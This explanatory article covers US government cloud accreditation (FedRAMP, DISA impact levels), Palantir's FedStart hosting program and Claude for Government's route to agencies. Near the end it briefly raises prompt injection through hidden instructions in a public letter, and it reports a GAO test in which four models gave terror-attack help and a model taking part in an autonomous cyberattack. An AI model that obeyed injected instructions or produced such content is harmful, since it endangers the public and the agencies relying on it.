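# Palantir FedStart and the security accreditation of AI for US government use

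## What do FedRAMP High, IL5 and IL6 certify?

Palantir FedStart is a paid program, begun in about 2023, through which the US data-analytics company Palantir runs other companies' software inside its own government cloud. It hosts Claude for Government, among other products, which the AI developer Anthropic built on its Claude language models for US public bodies. A federal agency generally may not use a cloud service until it has passed a government security review. Companies buy into FedStart because the review is costly and Palantir has already taken its own cloud through it.

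FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews the security of cloud services for the whole US government, and FedRAMP High is its strictest baseline. The Pentagon has a separate scale, on which Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive unclassified data and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers data up to Secret. None of these labels by itself gives an agency permission to use a product.

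### Why an agency cannot simply subscribe

When a federal employee pastes documents into an AI service, government data moves onto the vendor's servers, and the duties that come with a government system move with it. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the cloud rulebook of the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), treats such a vendor as essentially a contractor that operates an information system for the employee's agency.

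Every agency has to rate its systems as low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm that would follow if data leaked, was changed without permission or became unavailable. A senior official then has to sign an authority to operate (ATO), accepting the risk of running that system. If each agency reviewed every cloud service itself, the same vendor would go through the same review dozens of times. The White House budget office (OMB) created FedRAMP in December 2011 to avoid that duplication, according to its *Modernizing the Federal Risk Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2023). Congress wrote the program into law in 2022 and placed it in the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency.

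### One service on its way through review

Suppose a small company sells an AI assistant that runs on a commercial cloud, and it wants FedRAMP High by the older route, Rev5.

The company begins by drawing the authorization boundary, which encloses the hardware, software and services that the review will cover. For the assistant, this would include the web application, the stored conversations, the servers that run the model, the logging tools and the administrators' accounts. If the assistant sends text to an outside service that FedRAMP has not approved, the company has to describe the connection and the data that flows over it, so that a reviewer can judge what a break-in there would expose. FedRAMP staff added a section for these connections to their templates in 2023, along with stricter instructions for boundary diagrams, because applicants kept getting both wrong.

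Next come the controls. These are individual security measures from a catalog called SP 800-53, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. The list for High in the FedRAMP (2026) rules ranges widely: disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals, blocking network traffic by default, red-team exercises, a second processing site, fire suppression. They concern the system around a model and say nothing about how the model answers. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023) has the count for each baseline:

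| FedRAMP baseline | Controls |
|---|---|
| High | 410 |
| Moderate | 323 |
| Low | 156 |
| Tailored (low-impact software services) | 66 tested, 90 attested |

The Tailored figures also add up to 156, but there is less testing because the provider only has to attest to the other 90. The totals can mislead in another way, because many controls contain blanks. For example, a control may require the system to log out idle users but leave the number of minutes open. FedRAMP used to fill in many of these blanks, but in its 2026 rules it is removing the vast majority of the values it had set. Two services can therefore meet the same control with different settings, and an agency has to read the documents to find out which settings each service uses.

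An independent assessor then tests the controls and reports the results. For a High application, the assessment must be no more than three months old. An assessor can update an older one, up to a limit of nine months, by reviewing what has changed since.

On this route the company also needs a sponsor, a federal agency that wants the service and is willing to review it and sign an ATO for it. The agency sends the signed letter to FedRAMP, which checks that the package is complete and grants its certification. After that, the sponsor is, in FedRAMP's words, "just another customer". The main purpose of the program is to let a second agency read the same package, work out what it must configure and operate itself, and sign its own ATO without repeating the tests.

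Monitoring continues for as long as the certification lasts. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes quarterly reports that list accepted vulnerabilities, incidents, major changes and the agencies using the service. A provider sorts each significant change into one of three categories. Routine changes need no notice. "Adaptive" changes need notice within ten business days after the work is finished. "Transformative" changes, which bring security risks that need close review, require notice 30 business days before the work starts. An AI company that swaps in a new model must initially classify the change itself. The most serious incidents in a High system require a first report within 15 minutes.

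### Who accepts the risk

People often speak of a product as "authorized for government use", which runs together three decisions by three different bodies.

| Approval | Who issues it | What it covers | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP certification (until 2026, "authorization") | FedRAMP | One cloud service, for reuse across government | FedRAMP accepts none |
| Provisional authorization (PA) | DISA's authorizing official | One cloud service at a stated Impact Level, for Pentagon customers | DISA acknowledges the service's risk; the customer's official must still accept the risk to the mission |
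| Authority to operate (ATO) | An official of the agency that uses the service | That agency's system, including its use of the service | That official |

FedRAMP certifies that a standardized assessment took place and that the results are adequate for an agency to base a decision on. By its own account, it grants no ATO "of any kind" and accepts no risk on behalf of any agency.

The Pentagon authorizes the use of cloud services in two steps. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) first decides whether a service is secure enough to host military data and, if so, issues a provisional authorization (PA). The Pentagon office that wants to use the service, which DISA calls the mission owner, then needs an authorization to operate (ATO) from its own authorizing official. That official must consider the PA but still accepts the risk for the mission.

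DISA grants a PA to a specific service, never to a company, so a vendor with one approved product cannot claim approval for another. Software that runs on another provider's approved cloud benefits from the host's security measures but still needs its own PA, which it may lose if the host loses its PA. The assessment does not determine whether the service is ready to connect to NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network.

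### The Impact Levels

The Pentagon's impact levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 without renumbering the rest, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported at the time.

| Level | Data it admits | Minimum baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Data cleared for public release and some other unclassified data of low sensitivity | FedRAMP Moderate |
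| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) and other nonpublic mission data | FedRAMP Moderate plus Pentagon requirements |
| IL5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | FedRAMP High plus Pentagon requirements |
| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | FedRAMP High plus Pentagon requirements and a set of controls for classified systems |

CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. The official responsible for the data decides whether it belongs at IL4 or IL5.

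How far a FedRAMP approval carries a vendor up this scale depends on the level. At IL2 it is enough: DISA treats any service with FedRAMP Moderate or High as approved, without a written PA. At IL4 a service with FedRAMP High gets most of the way, subject to some readiness checks and a look at the vendor's policy on staff clearances. At IL5 High is only the starting point. A Pentagon component has to sponsor the service, an assessor tests the additional military requirements, and DISA's own staff weigh the overall risk before its authorizing official decides. So FedRAMP High and IL5 are not two names for one thing, although vendors often list them side by side. DISA also warns against the phrase "FedRAMP Impact Level 5", since the numbered levels exist only at the Pentagon. (Its guide still names FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board as the preferred route to a PA. A new FedRAMP Board had already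 replaced that body in 2024, according to GSA's *FedRAMP board launched to support safe, secure use of cloud services* (2024).)

Users reach IL6 services over SIPRNet, the military's Secret network, or over other approved circuits. The provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to IL6, separate from everything else it runs, and may offer the service only under contract to a federal department or agency. When the provider's facility is off government premises, the industrial security rules for classified work also apply, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviews the assessment jointly with DISA. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for example, has IL2 approval for its ordinary US East and West regions, IL4 and IL5 approval for a government region, and IL6 approval for a Secret region.

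IL6 covers information classified up to Secret, but some trade reports on Palantir wrongly treat it as authorization for Top Secret work. An IL6 authorization does not show whether a company is approved to handle Top Secret systems. Missions above Secret fall outside DISA's cloud guide and follow other Pentagon policies, and the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds.

### The 2026 rules

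In June 2026 FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which change its terminology and the process for entering the program. FedRAMP renamed "authorization" to "certification" so that people would not confuse it with an ATO. Four classes replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels, and services that held High are now Class D.

| Class | What FedRAMP presumes it is adequate for | Ways in, December 2026 |
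|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing and uses with negligible risk | 20x, open since August 3 |
| B | Most low-impact systems | 20x, open since August 31; Rev5, usually with a sponsor |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | 20x, open since August 31; Rev5, usually with a sponsor |
| D | Most systems at any impact level | Rev5 with a sponsor |

FedRAMP's lettered classes measure how much evidence a provider has committed to supplying, and how often. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as levels of security, but FedRAMP rejects that reading. Some vendors with excellent security may stop at Class A or B because the reporting for a higher class would push their government price above their commercial one. An agency may also use a Class B or C service in a high-impact system if it adds its own safeguards.

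Rev5 certification relies on long written accounts of each control, while the newer 20x type uses a set of security indicators that software checks continuously. The FedRAMP (2026) ruleset requires at least two automated checks per indicator and six months of history for Class C, and at least four checks and 18 months for Class D. For entry at Class A, a recent report from a SOC 2 Type II audit, a common commercial security audit, is enough.

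For a small company, the most important change is probably that 20x applicants don't need an agency sponsor. They apply directly to FedRAMP, through what its *Choosing a Certification Path* calls the Program path. The old process required companies to find an agency willing to go first, however good their engineering was. FedRAMP has opened a temporary Rev5 pipeline, only for Classes B and C, for companies that lost their sponsors during the government's contract cuts of 2025 and early 2026. The first full 20x certification at Class C came by early November, according to FedRAMP's own log (2026).

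Providers cannot yet obtain Class D through this route, which requires no sponsor. In September, FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposed a pilot for at most ten services, with applications in the first days of December. The pilot has not begun. In its *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Update* (2026), Lazarus Alliance, a firm that advises applicants, says the new start is in January 2027 and revised dates are due by mid-December. It expects this phase of the program to last until at least June. FedRAMP expects 20x Class D to demand more than today's High.

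FedRAMP is closing the older Rev5 route. Its new rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, with grace periods for existing certifications. FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). It is less clear when existing Rev5 approvals will end. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026) reports a plan to retire them by December 31, 2028. But in its May preview of the rules, FedRAMP wrote that the approvals would stay available "through at least" that day, so that is the earliest they would end.

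A company that wants a new High certification of its own in December 2026 can therefore get one only by first finding an agency that will sign an ATO, then applying before June 11. If 20x Class D is still in its pilot by then, which is quite possible on the current schedule, companies outside the pilot will be unable to apply for High for a time.

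## What has Palantir had accredited, and how does FedStart pass it on?

FedStart runs on the Palantir Federal Cloud Service (PFCS), which Palantir built for its own software and later opened to other companies.

### Palantir's own approvals

Palantir released PFCS in 2019 with a FedRAMP Moderate approval and a provisional authorization at IL5. In October 2022 DISA approved a new Secret region at IL6. Palantir (2022) said at the time that Microsoft and Amazon were the only other companies whose clouds had that approval. By September 2025 Palantir counted six such providers, including itself, in a statement carried in Benzinga's *Palantir Expands FedStart Program To Help SaaS Firms Meet Federal Security Standards* (2025). The same statement announced a Level 2 certificate, separate from the cloud approvals, under CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for checking that its contractors protect CUI.

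Palantir received FedRAMP High after IL6. FedRAMP's public Marketplace entry, *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, dates the certification to November 19, 2024, and Palantir announced it on December 3. According to Palantir, its authorizations at High cover everything it sells, including its data platforms Foundry and Gotham, its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's data, and FedStart. Palantir had already held IL5 for five years when it received High. DISA now treats High as the starting point for IL5, but Palantir got its IL5 approval under an earlier version of the rules.

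The Marketplace entry is for PFCS Supporting Services (PFCS-SS), the package that includes Claude for Government. In early June 2026 it showed six authorizations and 23 reuses. Those numbers cover the whole package and don't measure how many agencies use Claude or any other single product in it. FedRAMP is retiring the package's certification type, Rev5, and the hosted products will presumably depend on Palantir to move the package to 20x in time.

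In February 2026 DISA extended the IL5 and IL6 approvals beyond Palantir's cloud regions. Customers can now run the same software, under the name PFCS Forward, on hardware they choose, either in their own data centers or at the "edge", for example on a small computer in the back of a vehicle. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward* reported that FedStart products can run in these places too. Every customer inherits the same package of evidence, including a record in eMASS, the Pentagon's system for authorization files. Palantir claims this means "software security controls" don't need to be assessed again at each site. The claim covers only software, so somebody still has to secure the room and the machine, and the customer's own official still has to sign an ATO.

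### How a product gets in

FedStart dates from 2023 at the latest. Palantir was already recruiting partners for it in *The Future of GovTech*, a brochure with a 2023 copyright, and promised them a managed environment that "meets every control for FedRAMP and IL5".

To use FedStart, a company must first package its software in containers. A container bundles a program with the libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on any server. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, runs containers across many servers and restarts them when they fail. The company also writes a Helm chart, a set of templates that specifies which containers Kubernetes should start and how to connect them. Many software companies already work this way, which makes the move much easier for them than for companies with older software.

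Palantir's *Getting started*, a guide for FedStart customers, sets some conditions:

- Containers may not run as "root", the account with unlimited rights.
- The parts of the product must encrypt traffic between them with TLS 1.2 or later, using ciphers compatible with FIPS, the federal standards for cryptography.
- The product may depend on only a few of Amazon's managed services, namely its RDS databases and its S3, EFS and EBS storage. The company has to bring a self-hosted replacement for anything else.

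The last condition could require the most work from an AI startup, because these companies often rent their search index or analytics from another provider.

The company then adds a few lines to its chart. One addition gives each container an encryption certificate that Palantir manages, and another makes the product reachable from outside through a Palantir web domain. The company uploads the containers to a registry that Palantir has approved, publishes a release and installs it in a FedStart environment. When the company publishes a newer release, Palantir's deployment system proposes an upgrade.

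That deployment system is called Apollo, and it works on top of Rubix, Palantir's hardened version of Kubernetes. Rubix encrypts all traffic, and it authenticates and logs every interaction between workloads. It also destroys each server after at most 48 hours and starts a fresh one, as Palantir's *The Rubix substrate* explains. An intruder who takes over one server therefore loses it within two days, and security patches arrive with the replacement. (Two Palantir engineers gave the limit as 72 hours in a talk summarized by yarkhinephyo, in *Learning Points*, so it has evidently varied.)

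Apollo determines how to install, upgrade or roll back the hundreds of services in an environment. For an upgrade, it builds a second copy of the service next to the running one, monitors the new copy's performance and gradually moves the traffic over. It also gives engineers a current inventory of software components and their known vulnerabilities, according to Palantir's *Apollo for Scalable Continuous Deployment*. In a government environment, an authorized US person must approve any change that affects security. Apollo can automate the rest of a release while enforcing that approval.

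NIST takes a long time to validate new cryptographic software, and the engineers said in their talk that Palantir cannot use the features of newer operating-system kernels until NIST has validated the software. A company that rents this environment through FedStart probably has to wait too.

Palantir also handles the discussions with the government about authorization, the compliance documents, the continuous monitoring and the control assessments, according to AWS Marketplace's *Palantir FedStart*. Many FedRAMP controls are procedures rather than technology, and Palantir gives companies templates to follow for these.

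### What a chatbot inherits

Second Front, a competitor that also hosts other companies' software for government, describes how inherited controls are documented. The host writes a customer responsibility matrix that sorts every control into one of three groups: "common" controls, which the host provides entirely; "hybrid" controls, which the host and customer share; and "system specific" controls, which are left to the customer. In its own security plan, the customer can refer to the host's package for an inherited control instead of describing how the control works.

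Suppose the small company with the AI assistant puts it on FedStart. Seven controls from the NIST catalog might divide as follows:

| Control | What Palantir and its cloud supplier do | What the assistant's maker does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access (PE-3) | Guard the data center | Nothing | Inherited |
| Protection of data in transit (SC-8) | Enforce encryption and supply certificates | Uses the certificates | Inherited |
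| System monitoring (SI-4) | Watch network traffic and server logs | Records logins and what users do in the assistant | Shared |
| Fixing flaws (SI-2) | Replace servers and patch the base software | Updates its own code and libraries | Shared |
| Change control (CM-3) | Enforce approvals and roll out releases | Prepares and tests each release, including a new model | Shared |
| Access enforcement (AC-3) | Control access to the infrastructure | Decides which user can open which conversation or file | Maker's own |
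| Developer testing (SA-11) | Scan the finished containers | Tests the assistant for security flaws while building it | Maker's own |

This division is illustrative, but other platforms divide responsibilities similarly. On Cloud.gov, a hosting platform that the government runs for its agencies, an application's owner must configure its logging, manage its passwords and keys, test its security and prepare for incidents, according to Cloud.gov's *Shared responsibilities*. Palantir's *Shared security responsibility model*, which concerns Foundry, makes customers responsible for their data and for the settings that determine who can access it. The agency also decides which employees get accounts and which documents they may upload.

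So the brochure's promise about "every control" can only apply to the environment. FedStart saves a company a great deal of infrastructure work, but some of the most likely leaks in an AI assistant are in the work left to the company. If the assistant searches shared files and ignores their permissions, it can answer an employee's question from a document the employee isn't allowed to open, even with encryption and fresh servers.

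### Who has completed the process, and how fast

A company's announcement that it has "joined FedStart" means that it has a contract with Palantir, but it may not have an approval yet. Tangram Flex's *Tangram Pro™ Leverages Palantir's FedStart Infrastructure* (2024) announced a partnership "in order to become fully IL5 compliant" for a tool that helps engineers design software systems. Intelligence Community News' *Virtualitics joins Palantir's FedStart program* reported that Virtualitics, which sells AI for military readiness planning, joined in June 2025 with the same goal. Knightscope, a maker of security robots, agreed to run its software in Palantir-managed clusters on Amazon's government cloud, with outside assessments every quarter, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope joins Palantir's FedStart Program to enter U.S. federal marketplace*. When the cybersecurity company Oligo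 joined in June 2026, TMCnet (2026) quoted Palantir's head of FedStart, Ali Monfre, as saying that Oligo could now "accelerate its path" to FedRAMP High and IL5. Anthropic also began with such an announcement, in April 2025.

Grafana Labs, which makes dashboards for monitoring software, got further, announcing in April 2025 that it had obtained FedRAMP High through FedStart (Grafana Labs, 2025). Its government product appears in the Marketplace as part of Palantir's cloud service. This is the most direct way FedStart passes on an accreditation. The product becomes part of Palantir's package, and its accreditation then depends on Palantir keeping that package certified.

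Grafana Labs described its Pentagon accreditation in weaker terms, saying that it had "achieved compliance" with the IL5 requirements but not that DISA had issued a provisional authorization. DISA's guide requires one for hosted software, so a military buyer should ask to see it. Grafana may have had an easier time than most newcomers, because Palantir was already a customer and knew its software well.

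Palantir claims that FedStart can cut the time to an ATO "from years to months or even weeks", but this is a sales claim with little to check it against. Grafana Labs did not say when it started, so its case can't be used to measure the time saved. Palantir can shorten only the preparation, since it cannot promise when an agency's official will sign.

Palantir also keeps its prices private. The listing on Amazon's marketplace shows $1.00 a month per "FedStart Unit", but this is a placeholder, and customers negotiate the real price. According to a summary on the same page, fees rise with use. In its brochure, Palantir invites companies to compare the fee with what they would otherwise spend on consultants, auditors, cloud infrastructure and engineers' time, but it gives no figures for either. The comparison could easily come out differently for a company with one small government customer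 than for one that expects dozens.

### The partnership with Knox

Knox Systems runs a competing service that also hosts commercial software inside an approved government environment. In *Knox Gets Celonis FedRAMP Authorized Offering Agencies Alternative to Palantir*, Knox promoted a customer, the data-analytics company Celonis, as an alternative to Palantir and said it had got Celonis authorized in 45 days. Petersen (2026) reports in *Knox Unveils DISA IL5 Cloud Landing Zone* that Knox unveiled its own IL5 environment, sponsored by the US Space Force, in September 2026.

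A month later Knox and Palantir became partners. *Knox Systems And Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that they want to offer software companies a single path into civilian and defense agencies. Palantir contributes its accredited infrastructure, and Knox contributes what it says is the ability to deliver FedRAMP authorization in 90 days or less. Knox says it already serves more than 100 applications and has Adobe among its customers. The partnership covers FedRAMP and IL5, with no mention of IL6.

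The 90 days are Knox's own figure and apply only to FedRAMP. The announcement does not make clear whether a joint customer's product would run inside Knox's authorization boundary or Palantir's. That determines whose controls the product inherits and whose certification must remain valid.

### The Army memo

In 2025 the Army had a dispute over security in a system it was testing that relied on PFCS. The system was a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The weapons and software company Anduril led the work under a $100 million contract, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners.

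On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer who handled the prototype's authorization, signed a memo about its security. The trade publication Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and its report, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau), quoted Chiulli's finding of "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" and a complaint about a rush to add capabilities without real oversight. Reuters also saw the memo. Its report, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Stone, 2025), quoted Chiulli's statement that "We cannot control who sees what" and reported that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what they did.

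The prototype also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access, and that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk".

Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that the company had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had since turned on features that its Lattice software already had but that the first prototype did not include, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025). Luckey also accused the leakers of bad faith. Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Leonel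 Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone that the teams had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks, and that probably only one application still had vulnerabilities.

Palantir's statement may well be true, but it does not settle Chiulli's main complaints. A platform can be free of known vulnerabilities while the system built on it lets every user read everything. In the chatbot example, the maker was responsible for access enforcement and developer testing, and shared responsibility for monitoring. The prototype failed in roughly those areas. If Luckey is right, part of the problem was that nobody had switched on existing controls, and a review of the underlying cloud would not have caught that.

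The memo is weaker evidence about FedStart itself, because NGC2 was an Army prototype and the worst findings about outside software concerned applications that had not gone through the Army's assessment. A FedStart product with a completed approval has at least been assessed for FedRAMP.

The Army kept both companies. According to Palantir's announcement, in June 2026 it made Foundry the cloud data layer of NGC2 and Lattice the data layer for units in the field. The Army also changed how it admits outside software. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernizing command and control, said in August that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Security teams keep scanning the software while soldiers use it.

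## How did Claude reach civilian agencies through FedStart, and what other routes exist?

In April 2025 Palantir announced that Anthropic would use FedStart to bring the government Claude for Enterprise, the version of its Claude application that Anthropic sells to companies. It was to run on Google Cloud at FedRAMP High and IL5, and Palantir said that within months Anthropic would be able to start offering it to "millions" of federal employees. Anthropic was the first software vendor to use FedStart on Google's cloud, according to Palmer (2025), in *Google Public Sector and Palantir collaborate to bring Google Cloud to FedStart*.

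FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* explained that AI companies at the time could generally sell to agencies either by getting their own FedRAMP authorization or by going through a provider that already had one. Anthropic had shown interest in its own authorization but went through a provider first.

### What came of the plan

The civilian half of the plan worked. Before the end of 2025, FedScoop reported on an Anthropic offer to the government that included a certified version for "sensitive unclassified work". Palantir's package already had FedRAMP High authorization when Anthropic joined, which presumably saved a lot of time. Anthropic had a product at that level less than nine months after the announcement, which is quick, although the companies have not said when the engineering began.

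The product is now Claude for Government. Anthropic's *Claude for government*, its current page for public-sector buyers, lists the product as FedRAMP High but not IL5, and Anthropic gives no reason for the omission. Palantir's own IL5 approval is not enough, because hosted software needs separate approval. The Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk is unlikely to have helped Anthropic obtain it.

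In 2025, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, also promised federal workers "parity with the commercial experience". Anthropic has only partly delivered this. Claude for Government is a desktop application, with no website or mobile version. It lacked Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) and Cowork (a mode for longer tasks with files) until a beta in July 2026, which Anthropic announced in *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). But new models typically arrive shortly after their commercial release.

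Because Claude for Government runs on FedStart, the FedRAMP Marketplace lists it under Palantir's name. Agencies still sign their contracts with Anthropic, which also bills them.

It is hard to tell how many people use it. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) gives three figures from October:

- About 500 federal, state and local government organizations use Claude in some form.
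- The number of weekly users of Claude for Government has grown about eightfold since February.
- Usage across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year.

Only the first is an absolute number, and it covers every Claude product, so none of them shows whether Claude has reached anywhere near "millions" of federal workers. The growth also happened while Claude was almost free, since federal agencies could have it for $1 per user until October 31, 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). An older Anthropic FAQ put the standard price at $60 a month. The new agreement with GSA instead takes 40% off the price of usage, with no minimum purchase, and demand at that price will be a better test of agencies' interest in Claude.

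Growth continued in 2026 even though the government tried to ban the product. Early that year, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and many began to do so. FedRAMP certification did not protect Anthropic from the order. A federal judge first blocked the ban and then ruled it unlawful in August, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

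### Where a request goes

Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, a guide for agency security reviewers, explains where text goes when a federal caseworker uses Claude, for example to sort a folder of 200 letters by topic.

The caseworker signs in through a browser, where the agency's identity system checks the account, and then attaches the folder in the desktop application. The letters stay on the computer's disk, and the application reads them as needed. It then sends the question and the text it has read to the Claude for Government service, which forwards them to a model inside the FedRAMP High boundary and returns the answer. The service records some metadata about the request but doesn't keep the text.

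If Claude writes a short program to count the letters, the program runs in a virtual machine on the caseworker's computer. The virtual machine can reach the attached folder but not the caseworker's other files. It works on the real folder, though, so a bad program could still damage the letters.

Web search is the only feature that sends data outside the boundary. An administrator has to turn it on and acknowledge how the data will flow. Claude rewrites the caseworker's query as a generic search without identifying details, shows the caseworker the exact wording and, by default, waits for approval. The service then sends the query to an outside search provider, which has agreed to retain nothing. The approval step matters because the model does the rewriting, and a query can reveal what an agency is investigating even if it contains no names.

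Other connections start from the computer and never pass through the boundary. The application can open web pages directly, but only on sites the agency has added to a list, which starts empty. A connector for Microsoft 365 also calls Microsoft from the computer, and the list does not restrict it. The user must approve each email before Claude sends it through this connector, and administrators can't turn that requirement off.

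Afterwards, several records of the session exist in different places:

| Record | Where it is | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The employee's computer | The full text |
| Local audit log | The employee's computer | Tools used, permissions given, file operations |
| Optional export | A server the agency chooses | Each tool call's name, outcome, duration and approval |
| Request metadata | The Claude for Government service | Data about each request, without its text |
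| Compliance records | The Claude for Government service | Identity events and changes to settings |

Anthropic says that it cannot view these conversations. This protects the agency from snooping by Anthropic employees, and an intruder in the service would find no stored conversations to steal. But the text still passes through the service, because the model has to process a request to answer it. The protection therefore depends on the service not recording the text. An assessor can check this, but a later change could undo it. Anthropic says that its own sensitive operations need approval from two people.

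The same design makes misuse harder to detect. If an employee uses Claude to compile a file on a neighbor, the model may refuse, but Anthropic can't search old conversations for signs of misuse, so the agency has to. The optional export would show that Claude opened a file and whether the user approved it, but not what the user asked. Claude for Government has no built-in filter for outgoing content, but an agency can inspect the traffic at its own network proxy or collect the transcript, if it still exists, from the employee's computer. Since each conversation exists only on the device that created it, an agency that wants to investigate later needs backups from the start.

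### What the review leaves untested

Anthropic tells buyers that FedRAMP and the Pentagon's impact levels certify cloud services, and that AI models are "software components, not cloud services". On this view, a FedRAMP review covers the service that runs Claude, and Claude is a component of that service, roughly like the database behind a website. Claude therefore has no FedRAMP status of its own that transfers between services. The same model can be available at FedRAMP High through Claude for Government and have no certification through Anthropic's own API, which software developers use to call the model directly.

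FedRAMP certification leaves several questions open for the agency:

- Does Claude summarize a case file correctly, or does it leave out the paragraph that matters?
- Can hidden instructions in a letter from the public manipulate it?
- Do its answers lean toward one political side?
- Is it good enough to help decide who gets a benefit?

Security controls help a little with manipulation by limiting the damage. In the caseworker example, a malicious letter might fool the model, but the application would still require approval before sending an email. Finding out whether the letter fools the model requires a different kind of test.

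FedRAMP didn't add such tests when it decided to speed up reviews of AI services. The criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published for priority treatment set no standard for a chatbot's answers. They required features such as single sign-on, separation of customers' data, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers.

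In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. By then, agencies could get Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini through certified services. FedRAMP's reviewers do not test whether models produce such information, so the result doesn't mean they made a mistake.

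The models in a service can also change after it is certified. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to its certified ChatGPT service in August 2026, only weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous cyberattack. Amazon is stricter in one respect, because it authorizes each Claude model separately for its government cloud, but that authorization, too, concerns security.

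Other federal rules cover some of these gaps, and they put most of the work on the agency. In memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep humans overseeing it. Agencies had a year to comply. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, so the benefits question above would probably qualify, but sorting letters probably would not. In a second memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, the office told agencies to include "unbiased AI principles" requiring truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for language models.

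GSA has been working on its own contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to the revised version in August 2026, partly over these principles, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The security review has a conflict of interest because the companies under review pay the assessors who check their claims, as *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes.

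### The other routes

Agencies could already use Claude at FedRAMP High when Palantir announced the FedStart deal. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025) announced High and IL2 approval for Vertex AI, Google's service for running models, on April 2, 2025. Anthropic has also announced that Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, offers Claude at High, IL4 and IL5 in its government region. An office that needs Claude for IL5 data therefore has to use Bedrock, to the extent that the Pentagon's restrictions on Anthropic allow it to use Claude at all.

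Vertex AI and Bedrock give an agency access to the model, but the agency traditionally had to build or buy an application around it. This is less of an obstacle now that Anthropic lets customers connect its desktop application and Claude Code to their own cloud account. The security approval then depends on the cloud region they use.

A company can also seek its own certification. The main AI services stood as follows in late 2026, except that the entry for Grok dates from April:

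| Service | Who runs the certified environment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | Palantir | High |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock (government region) | Amazon | High, IL4 and IL5 |
| Claude on Vertex AI | Google | High |
| Claude Enterprise | Anthropic | In process, seeking 20x Moderate |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | OpenAI | 20x pilot, Class C (Moderate) |
| Gemini for Government | Google | High; also 20x Class B (Low) |
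| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Perplexity | 20x Class C |
| Grok Enterprise for Government | xAI | Seeking High, with a sponsor |

OpenAI was the first company on FedRAMP's priority list, in August 2025. FedRAMP dates OpenAI's certification to January 9, 2026, and OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate level in April. Google had an easier start because it could add Gemini for Government to a cloud package that had held High since 2019, as Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* shows. Google also supports the product at IL4, according to Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, got the first Class C certification under the full 20x rules.

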